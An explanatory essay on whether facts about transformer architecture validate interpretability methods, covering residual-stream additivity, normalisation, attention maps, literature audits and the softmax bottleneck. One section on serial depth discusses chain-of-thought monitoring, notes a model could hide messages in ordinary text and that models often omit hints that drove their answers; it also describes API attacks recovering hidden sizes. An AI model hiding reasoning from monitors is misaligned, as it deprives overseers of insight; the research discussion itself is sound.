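# Architectural facts as evidence that an interpretability method is valid

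## What a transformer computes and what it means for a method to be valid

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Most current work concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Anyone who has a transformer's weights, the numbers learned in training, can follow all of its arithmetic. But there are billions of weights, and none is labeled with a meaning. Researchers use interpretability methods to look for that meaning. Some methods divide a prediction into contributions from the network's parts, while others translate an intermediate vector into words or change it to see what happens.

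Researchers often defend an interpretability method with an architectural argument, which cites how the network is built rather than a test of the method on a trained network. For example, *VIAS* (2026), a paper on pushing a model toward several values at once, argues that each layer takes its input from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it, "hence editing the residual stream changes what the model does". Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which says the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, responds by asking what the stream is linear with respect to.

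For every part of the network, we can determine exactly whether it is linear in a given input. A function $f$ is linear in an input when $f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y)$ for all values $x, y$ of that input and all numbers $a, b$. If the input is a sum, we can then compute the output for each term separately and add the results, which lets us divide credit for the output among the terms. The same part of a transformer can be linear in one quantity but not in another, so a claim that it is linear needs to specify the quantity.

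### One layer in equations

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard computation, which is written below with column vectors.

Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For the token at position $i$, let $t_i$ be a list with a single one at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into a vector of $d$ numbers:

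$$x_i^0 = W_E\, t_i$$

This is linear in $t_i$, though all it does is pick out one column of the matrix.

Before a vector enters the next computation, the network normalises it. LayerNorm, the older of the two common forms, is

$$\mathrm{Norm}(z) = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $z$'s own entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Neither form is linear in $z$. Double $z$ and the divisor doubles too, so the output stays where it was, whereas a linear function's output would double. Elhage and colleagues traced the trouble to that one division. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, and one can merge $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring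 weights. If an analyst holds the divisor at the value it took on a particular input, what remains is linear apart from a constant. Many interpretability calculations do this, not always openly.

An attention head moves information between positions. Write $z_i$ for the normalised vector at position $i$. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q z_i$, a key $k_j = W_K z_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V z_j$, and then

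$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of each key vector. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The head's output is linear in the value vectors when the attention weights are fixed, but it is not linear in the $z$ vectors, because changing them also changes the weights. Elhage and colleagues use this distinction in a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights fixed. On the second run, the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) are a linear function of the input tokens. This holds for the attention-only models they studied, which had at most two layers, if normalisation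 is ignored.

Real models also contain MLPs, small networks that act on one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W_{\text{out}}\, n, \qquad n = g(W_{\text{in}}\, z)$$

The function $g$ acts on each number separately, and the entries of $n$ are the neuron activations. The output is linear in $n$ but not in $z$. For example, if $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, it maps 1 and −1 to 1 and 0, which sum to 1, but it maps their sum, 0, to 0. Freezing attention weights does not remove this nonlinearity, and Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work.

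After the last of $L$ layers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces one logit per vocabulary token:

$$\mathrm{logits}_i = W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(x_i^L)$$

The logits are linear in the normalised final vector, not in $x_i^L$ itself. Ferrando and colleagues omit the final normalisation and write the logits as $W_U$ times the raw stream, which makes the difference easy to miss. A softmax then converts the logits to probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits.

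### The residual stream as a sum

A layer consists of two sublayers, attention and then an MLP, and each adds its output to the vector it started from:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_i^{\,l,h}, \qquad x_i^l = \tilde{x}_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l})\big)$$

The running vector $x_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$. Let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ stand for the sublayer outputs in order. Substituting each line into the next gives

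$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{s=1}^{2L} u_s$$

The residual stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers, so it is linear in these terms. This property, called additivity, holds exactly on every input.

The outputs, however, depend on one another. In *Loopback Transformer*, Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use an expansion of the same form to compare network designs. They warn that its terms take the values they had on one actual nonlinear run, so the expansion is "a value decomposition, not a linear model or Jacobian" (a Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the response to small changes).

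In a toy stream that holds a single number, a sublayer's term in the sum can differ from the effect of deleting that sublayer, even though the sum is correct. Sublayer A adds twice its input to the stream. Sublayer B then adds the amount by which its input exceeds 4, or zero if it does not. If the stream starts at 1, A adds 2, B adds 0, and the result is 3. Deleting A lowers the result to 1, a drop of 2, which matches A's term. If the stream starts at 2, A adds 4, B adds 2, and the result is 8. Deleting A now also reduces B's output to 0, so the result falls to 2, a drop of 6, while A's term is 4.

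### Where the normalisation sits

The layer equations above normalise a vector on its way into a sublayer. Designers have tried other positions, and the choice decides which linearity statements are true. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, compare three:

$$\text{Post-LN: } \mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x)) \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)) \qquad \text{Peri-LN: } x + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$$

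where $F$ is the attention or MLP sublayer. The original transformer was Post-LN. Every sublayer there rescales the whole stream, so the plain sum fails. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), other placements have replaced it in modern models. The live choice is between normalising before a sublayer (Pre-LN) and normalising after it as well (Peri-LN, which that paper reports in OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3).

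Both Pre-LN and Peri-LN models add each sublayer's contribution to the residual stream, but they compute those contributions differently. In a Pre-LN model, the attention term is a plain sum over heads, and the MLP term is linear in the neuron activations. In a Peri-LN model, the sublayer's output goes through one more division before it joins the stream. Doubling every neuron activation in an MLP therefore leaves its contribution unchanged, and a head's contribution depends on the outputs of the other heads in its layer, since they share a divisor. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* denies that an MLP's contribution is linear even in its neurons, but it writes the MLP with the normalisation on the outside, so this particular objection does not apply to a Pre-LN model.

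The placement of normalisation also affects the size of the residual stream. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and found that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth under Pre-LN and roughly linearly under Peri-LN. Since the final normalisation divides by the size of the whole stream, a vector that an early layer adds may count for much less at the end than when it was added.

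Some recent models drop the plain sum altogether. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream of several parallel copies, held in a matrix $X_l$, with the update

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

The network computes the mixing matrices $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ partly from the stream, so they vary with the input. A different scheme, Attention Residuals, gives each sublayer a weighted sum of earlier outputs. Its weights are learned and come from a softmax over depth, whereas the standard design uses fixed coefficients of one (*Delta Attention Residuals*, 2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Attention Residuals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a variant that adds outputs without weights within blocks of eight sublayers and applies the weighting between blocks.

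An analyst can still write the residual stream in these models as a sum if it includes the coefficients from the run. A tool that assumes these coefficients all equal one will return wrong numbers. Additivity therefore depends on the model's design, and a paper that appeals to it has to specify the model.

### Which tools rest on which facts

Architectural arguments often involve direct logit attribution, the logit lens and attention maps. Direct logit attribution multiplies each component's output by the unembedding column for one token and reads the result as that component's share of the token's logit. Ferrando and colleagues derive it from the sum above and the linearity of the last step. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, to see which tokens the model would predict there. Attention maps display the weights $a_{ij}$ as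 a picture of which words mattered.

Steering adds a vector $v$, scaled by a number $\alpha$, to the residual stream at a chosen layer. One way to compute $v$, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), is to take the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate".

| Architectural fact | Exact statement | Tools it defends |
|---|---|---|
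| Additivity | $x^L = x^0 + \sum_s u_s$ on any given run, in Pre-LN and Peri-LN models with ordinary residual addition | Direct logit attribution, steering |
| Linear readout | Logits are linear in $\mathrm{Norm}(x^L)$, and in $x^L$ only with the divisor held fixed | Direct logit attribution, logit lens |
| One shared stream | $x^0, \dots, x^L$ all have $d$ entries, and every sublayer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it | Logit lens, steering |
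| Attention weights form an average | $a_{ij} > 0$ and $\sum_j a_{ij} = 1$; the head's output is linear in the values at fixed weights | Attention maps |

Every entry in the middle column is true but weaker than what users of the tool usually want. With steering, for instance, additivity guarantees that $\alpha v$ appears as a term in the final sum, but it does not determine how the later sublayers respond. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), which works with steering vectors, acknowledges that a fixed vector's effect depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

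### Faithfulness, and three kinds of claim

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties of explanations that papers tend to conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computed, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other, and it is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning.

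Usefulness does not show that a method is valid either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because they would trust the model at the right moments, even though every highlight would misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human judgement of explanations from tests of faithfulness, because someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would not need it. Sensible words from a logit lens halfway through a network are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

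They also reject any exemption for methods designed to be interpretable. "Inherent interpretability", they write, is a claim until someone verifies it, and later experiments cast doubt on attention, which researchers had treated as interpretable by construction. Because an explanation simplifies, it will fail on some inputs, so they ask how faithful it is for a given model, task and range of inputs rather than whether it is perfect. On that view, a method is valid for a particular claim when its explanations are faithful enough to support that claim, so it may be valid for one claim and not another.

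Some claims about a transformer are true because of its arithmetic alone. These claims, such as additivity, are called identities. We can prove them with algebra, and they hold for any weights.

An approximation replaces part of the network with something simpler and accepts a measurable error. The choice of which error to measure matters, because an error that is small in the activations can have a large effect on the model's output. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions, leave some of each activation unexplained. Ferrando and colleagues cite an estimate that this unexplained part is 1–15% of the variance, and a separate finding that these errors shift the model's next-token probabilities far more than random noise does.

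A claim about use concerns what the trained model relies on, such as the claim that a particular head supplies the name or that a particular direction controls refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes such statements as claims about causal influence within the model, so evidence for them has to address what would happen if the part were different. The usual test is to intervene on the part. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a researcher takes an MLP's output from a run on "Paris is in" and inserts it into a run on "Rome is in", and the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France". However, setting an output to zero can push the model into states it never normally enters, and later components sometimes compensate for the damage.

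Architectural arguments nearly always start from an identity about the model's arithmetic and end with a claim about what the trained model uses. This step is sometimes sound, as it is for the last MLP. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it, so with the divisor held fixed, that MLP's term in the sum is also its effect on the logits. For earlier components, the term can differ from the effect, as it did in the toy stream when the stream started at 2 but not when it started at 1, and we can't tell from the sum alone whether the two differ. When does an identity about the arithmetic support a claim about use?

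## How often papers argue from architecture instead of testing

Nobody seems to have counted how often interpretability papers defend a method with an architectural argument. Five searches of arXiv, where most machine learning papers first appear, and one of PubMed, a medical research database, found no such count. The searches did not cover blogs, where interpretability researchers also publish. Several teams have counted related things, such as how many papers test their explanations or state their assumptions. None of these counts separates out the papers that appeal to architecture, so we can't work out the rate from them.

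Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, a paper on genomics, came closest to measuring how often papers argue from architecture. They had a language model read 3,575 papers from a search for interpretable machine learning in genomics and record whether each gave an explicit reason for its choice of method. The coding instructions accepted a mathematical property, earlier evidence of faithfulness or computational convenience, so an architectural argument would have been counted together with other reasons. They published no separate figure for this question, and their check of the coding against human judgement, on 100 papers, doesn't report agreement on it. They do report that 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method and that nearly half relied on looking at the output and judging whether it made sense.

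Even a stated reason may be weak evidence that a method is valid. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both score how much each part of an input mattered, and both are built so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its prediction on a baseline input. This is an identity, much like additivity. Zhou and colleagues ran both methods on the same three DNA models and compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions. The average overlap was 0.494 (the number of shared positions divided by the number that either method picked), or about 13 shared positions out of 20. The methods therefore disagreed on about a third of the top positions, even though both satisfy the identity.

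### How many papers claim to test faithfulness

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed explainability research at the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They describe the sample as papers from 2023 and 2024, but their results table lists ICLR 2025 instead of ICLR 2023. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, and had it answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 that remained. On average across the conferences, 77% of papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness with experiments, and 11% claimed to define interpretability or explainability formally.

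The other 44% may include papers that are theoretical, that test something other than faithfulness, or that offer no defence at all, so it is not a measure of how many papers rely on something like architecture instead of testing. The 56% is also uncertain. The model recorded what papers claimed, not whether their experiments were any good, and the share ranged from 49% at NeurIPS 2023 to 63% at ICLR 2024.

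To check the model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. The 25 checks were also spread over 20 different questions, so they provide almost no evidence about agreement on the faithfulness question.

Another of the 20 questions, whether a paper was mainly about models that are "interpretable-by-construction", is closer to architectural arguments. The model labeled about half of the papers yes. In 2025 the share was lower at two more applied conferences, with 38% at CVPR (computer vision) and 30% at ACL (language). These papers make claims about how a model is built, but they may also test those claims, and the published averages don't show how many do both. Comparing the two answers paper by paper would probably give the best available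 estimate, at least for models designed to be interpretable. It would still miss papers that apply a logit lens or a steering vector to an ordinary transformer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, and their main results cover the 34 who had used tools to explain an already trained model. Eight of them (23.5%) had not evaluated whether the explanations were correct. Five of the eight expected the explanations to be correct anyway because they matched what they had expected to see, which is a judgement of plausibility. The other three weren't sure. No answer option mentioned the model's architecture, and only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts and steps inside a network produce a behaviour. When asked why they had picked their method, 53% cited easy implementation or good documentation, 47% cited popularity,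 and 29% cited rigorous research. Many users seem to choose a tool without needing an argument for its validity.

The remaining nine respondents used only models that they considered inherently interpretable, and none of them checked explanations with a quantitative metric. Moshkovitz and colleagues say this is consistent with faithfulness being "given by construction" for such models. This is an architectural argument, although their paper asks the field for testable claims. The argument is sound under their definition of inherently interpretable models, which includes only models whose decision logic is explicit and small enough for a person to follow. With a short decision tree, the explanation and the model are the same thing. But the survey relied on the respondents' own judgment that their models were of this kind, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against taking a model's inherent interpretability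 on trust. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) repeats their warning for deep learning.

### Audits of mechanistic papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked only at mechanistic interpretability. They asked whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experimental result shows that a particular mechanism caused a behaviour. One example involves activation patching, the kind of swap between runs that changed "Italy" to "France" earlier. Researchers who conclude from a changed output that the model normally produces its answer through the patched activation are assuming that the patch did not switch on another route that is usually dormant. Lin and Liu cite a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues, which showed that patching can produce the expected change through a direction that the behaviour may not depend on.

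In the first audit, one coder examined ten prominent papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five reported a score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to follow. Three more did so with some caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished the score from the assumptions the causal claim needed. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to cover several kinds of method, and they say the results do not estimate how common the problem is.

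In the second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. This is weak support for the audit's main result, that none of the 30 has a section on identification assumptions, because an abstract can't show whether the full paper has one. The coders also agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how fully each disclosed its assumptions. Either 19 or 26 papers offered a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements.

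Neither audit specifically examines architectural arguments. Several of the ten papers report experiments that intervened on the model, and the complaint is that they omit a premise needed to get from the experiment to the conclusion. An architectural argument also omits a premise, and it provides less evidence because it includes no experiment.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* includes a pilot count that gives a rough idea of how often mechanistic papers intervene. A language model classified 186 claims from 50 papers by the kind of evidence behind them. For 150 claims, the evidence came from a method that changes something in the network, such as patching, ablation or steering. The other 36 rested on observation alone, for instance of attention weights. The typical mechanistic claim therefore seems to have an experiment behind it, but the 50 papers were not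 a random sample. The team picked them to span the main types of method, several of which consist of interventions.

In the same count, the wording of 53.5% of claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method could support. A typical case is a paper that shows some information can be read out of an activation and then says that the model "encodes" it. If conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count against a paper, the figure falls to 47%. The paper reporting the count treats 47–54% as the robust range, but this looks too narrow, because the figure was only 41.9% when the same language model coded the claims again through an automated pipeline. The paper also warns that the figure measures how readers could take the wording and is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

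### Why testing with people is a different matter

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read the 253, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

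The other 18,001 papers counted as untested without anyone reading them. If a paper ran a user study but didn't mention it in the abstract, it fell into this group. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search missed nine out of ten studies, the true figure would only be 7%. Other counts suggest that it may have missed more. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 11% of the papers they surveyed claimed a user study. An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, 2022), found that one in five papers evaluated with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. These reviews covered different papers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but "under 1%" is probably too low for research at the major conferences.

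Whatever the right number is, it doesn't measure faithfulness, because people can do better with an unfaithful explanation, as with the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. Suh and colleagues report that many of the studies they read asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable. A faithful explanation can also be useless to the doctor or pilot who receives it. To test whether direct logit attribution is faithful, a researcher needs to change a component and see whether the logit moves as the attribution predicts, which requires no participants. A mechanistic paper without a user study may therefore have tested what it needed to.

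Suh and colleagues found a version of the architectural argument among the 109 papers they read that had no human evaluation. One reason they list for this is that a paper called its method explainable by design and concluded that it needed no experiments with people. They don't say how many of the 109 argued this way. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, collected 25 papers that made a similar claim, that people can interpret specifications written in formal logic. Three of the 25 cited research in support, and none tested the claim with people.

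### What the justifications look like

Six texts show how the argument works in practice. They are illustrations, and they don't tell us how common each kind of justification is.

Three of them concern the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues appealed to the stream's "deeply linear structure", but they also ran experiments. In a two-layer model, for example, they used algebra to identify the terms in the expanded sum. They then used an ablation to find out which ones mattered, removing groups of terms and measuring how much worse the predictions became.

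*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* relies much less on architecture because it measures whether the added vector changes the model's output in the intended way. This directly tests the claim that the vector changes behaviour, and the argument would hold without any mention of additivity. *VIAS* looks at how layers use the stream and infers that editing it changes what the model does. A researcher can check this conclusion by editing the stream and looking at the output. When a steering paper reports such results, they are the evidence, and the architectural sentence explains why someone thought of the method.

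The other three texts are about attention maps, and their argument depends more on the architectural statement. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls attention weights "a direct indication" of which parts of the data the model finds most important. It offers no test of its own at that point, and then describes the published dispute over whether the weights explain anything. The claim needs a test because it treats a word's weight in an average as a measure of how much the word matters to the model.

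*Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* takes the same step. Its model reads clinical reports and estimates how likely a patient is to die within a given period. The paper uses attention maps to highlight the sentences that the model "deemed most crucial during the decision-making process". In one example, the model gave a patient an 86% risk of death within 29 months. Sentences that mentioned the patient's heart conditions and certain treatments received higher attention scores, and the paper attributes the risk score mainly to these factors. It suggests that the names of exams such as PET scans received less attention because they are routine. This explanation is medically plausible, but testing whether the heart conditions raised the risk score would require deleting those sentences and running the model again.

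*Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems*, a review of clinical AI, is more careful. It uses "architectural interpretability" for attention weights drawn over a heart trace, and suggests, as a hypothesis and not an established finding, that they may earn clinicians' trust more readily than explanations added after training. But the hypothesis is about trust, and clinicians could trust attention weights that aren't faithful. The review also cites an analysis of 62 studies from 2018 to 2025 on explainable AI for clinical decisions, in which attention was the dominant method for sequential data.

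*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that researchers had used attention weights extensively to interpret language models but had only recently begun to study explicitly whether they should. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made a similar complaint about other tools, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that a model seems to rely on. They argued that the field depended too much on intuition and that this had already led to some illusory progress. They advised researchers to keep their intuitions but turn them into hypotheses that an experiment could disprove.

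## The view that architecture guarantees what simple methods find

Some facts about how a transformer is built are enough to answer some questions about every model with that design, whatever its weights. The argument from architecture starts with these facts. A more ambitious version of the argument is that the design also guarantees what simple tools find inside trained models.

### Limits that hold for any weights

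In the layer equations above, the causal mask restricts an attention head at position $i$ to summing over positions $j \le i$. Attention is the only step in which positions exchange information, so at every layer the residual stream at position $i$ depends only on the tokens up to $i$. In "the bank of the river", nothing at "bank" can depend on "river". If a tool seems to show that the model represents the riverside meaning at "bank", either the model inferred that meaning from earlier words or the tool is wrong. The mask doesn't show which earlier words the model used.

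The length $d$ of the hidden vector limits the output in a similar way, because the vocabulary usually has far more than $d$ tokens. Suppose we collect the logits for $n$ prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$, and the normalised final vectors for the same prompts as the columns of $H$. Then

$$Q = W_U H, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(Q) \le d$$

where the rank is the number of independent columns. However many prompts we try, the logits stay within a space of at most $d$ dimensions, so the model can't produce every possible set of next-token probabilities. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that it also distorts the training signal that passes back through the unembedding.

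In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the bottleneck to measure the hidden size of closed models. They sent a model many random prompts and counted the independent logit vectors it returned. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden vector has 2,048 entries, the count rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. The same method showed that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) derived the same limit at about the same time.

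Providers have since restricted what their interfaces reveal. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) still estimated the hidden size using only the probability of each token the model wrote. Their average error across 32 open models was 23%, and they got four exactly right. However, the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters.

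These attacks work because they measure the size of a vector, which the architecture fixes. Even here, the architecture guarantees only an upper limit, and training determines how many dimensions the vectors span. GPT-2 Small has hidden vectors with 768 entries, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757 and traced the difference to the model's final vectors, which effectively span only 757 dimensions.

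### Serial depth and chains of thought

A transformer also has a fixed number of layers. It can do many calculations in parallel, but it uses up layers when each step needs the previous result. Within one pass, information can move up to the next layer or across to a later position, but it can't move back down. A result from a late layer can reach the first layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Many models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them far more steps in a row than one pass allows.

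Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret, such as a written token. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, they calculated an upper bound of 11,662 operations.

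Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a slightly different version of the measure:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $S$ is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms appear because a computer can add $n$ numbers in pairs, which takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. A model with 60 layers and 8,192 entries per vector, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about $60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$. Doubling the number of entries per vector adds only 240 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open models and that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

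This bound gives a reason to read chains of thought. If a task needs more dependent steps than the bound allows, the model has to pass some intermediate results through its text, where a person or another model can look for signs of bad behaviour. The argument holds for any weights, but it depends on the architecture. Some experimental models feed their final vector back into the first layer instead of writing a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of passes. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times deeper than the models just before it. They suggest that this may help explain why its chains of thought are harder to monitor, but the cause is unclear.

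The bound shows that information has to pass through the tokens, but not that a reader will understand it or that the text states the model's reasoning. Before calculating the depth, the researcher decides whether to count tokens as interpretable, and this decision can change the result a great deal. DiffusionGemma writes by revising a whole block of text several times. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if what passes between revisions is counted as uninterpretable, and 1.1 times if it is counted as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that a token is a snapshot of part of the computation rather than an explanation of it, and that a transformer could in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

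Many tasks also need fewer steps than the bound, so the model can solve them without relying on what it writes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the text often leaves out what drove the answer. In one experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

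In other studies that Barez and colleagues cite, models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler such as a row of dots. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer and only give the model more positions to work with in parallel. Better answers after more text are therefore weak evidence that the text contains the reasoning. Yet when Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, it labeled 21.7% as relying on the text as an account of a model's computation.

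Barez and colleagues also use the architecture to argue the opposite. They write that because a transformer computes many things in parallel, a step-by-step account will typically leave out some influences. This argument needs testing too. By their own definition, a faithful account has to mention only the causes that mattered, not every internal computation, and parallel computation doesn't prevent a model from naming those causes.

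### From linear interfaces to linear features

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as which country a text is about, from a weighted sum of the entries in an activation. Probes often work well on transformers. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that this success is "a consequence of architectural necessity".

They make four assumptions:

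- Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
- The unembedding, and the matrices $W_O W_V$ through which an attention head copies information, act linearly on the stream.
- The same weights apply at every position.
- The logits are $W_U x^L$.

A feature, in their terms, is any function $f$ that assigns a value to each context $c$, which is a text and a position in it. Let $h(c)$ be the model's vector in that context. They call a feature communicable if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and some fixed weighting $\phi$ of the logits recovers it:

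$$\phi^\top W_U\, h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

The function $g$ turns the feature's value into a number. It has to give different values different numbers, although the definition omits this requirement. Without it, we could set $\phi$ to zero, and every feature that occurs twice would be communicable.

Their main result, the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem, states that the part of $h(c)$ that matters for a communicable feature always lies in the same subspace, whatever the context. To prove it, they define $w = W_U^\top \phi$, so that the readout is $w \cdot h(c)$. If two contexts have the same readout, their vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to $w$. They then split each vector into a relevant part and a part orthogonal to $w$. The relevant parts from all contexts together span the subspace. The same proof works for a readout through an attention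 head, with $W_O W_V$ in place of $W_U$.

The split is unique only once we specify where the relevant part lies. The natural choice is along $w$, which makes the subspace the line through $w$. The theorem then means that if a fixed weighted sum recovers a feature, so does a fixed direction, which is true but almost the same as the assumption.

The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the features that interest researchers are linearly decodable, since a linear interface doesn't force them to be. For example, if two entries are each 0 or 1, no weighted sum of them recovers a feature that is present when exactly one entry is 1. An attention head can still copy both entries to another position, where an MLP with two neurons can decode the feature. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features which control where a head attends may not fit their theorem. Features that only an MLP decodes may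 not fit it either.

Saurez and colleagues try to fill this gap with the softmax bottleneck. With about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, the tokens' unembedding vectors have to share directions. They argue that the best way to do this is to build each token's vector from a few meaningful features, so that "cat" and "dog" share a mammal direction. But the bottleneck only forces the vectors to share directions, and the vectors in a random matrix of the same shape do that too. Whether the shared directions are meaningful depends on the language and on what training finds. The proof compares the meaningful arrangement with only one alternative, giving every token its own direction.

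The assumption that the logits are $W_U x^L$ also leaves out the final normalisation, although the paper lists GPT-2 and Llama among the models that satisfy its assumptions. An appendix shows that LayerNorm maps a fixed direction to another fixed direction but divides the feature's strength by the standard deviation of the whole vector, so normalisation may change which of two contexts has the stronger feature. Suppose the readout after normalisation is 2 in one context and 1 in another, and the divisors are 1 and 5. Before normalisation, the readouts are 2 and 5. Saurez and colleagues propose to measure a feature's strength by projecting $h(c)$ onto its direction, which would rank these two contexts in the wrong order if $h(c)$ is the raw stream.

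### The Self-Reference Property

Their second theorem is more useful in practice if it is true. It states that a token's own vector gives the direction of the feature that the token stands for:

$$h_t \propto d_f$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector the model produces for token $t$, and $d_f$ is the direction of that token's feature. A researcher could find the France feature anywhere in the model without labeled examples, by running the model on the single word "France" and using the resulting vector.

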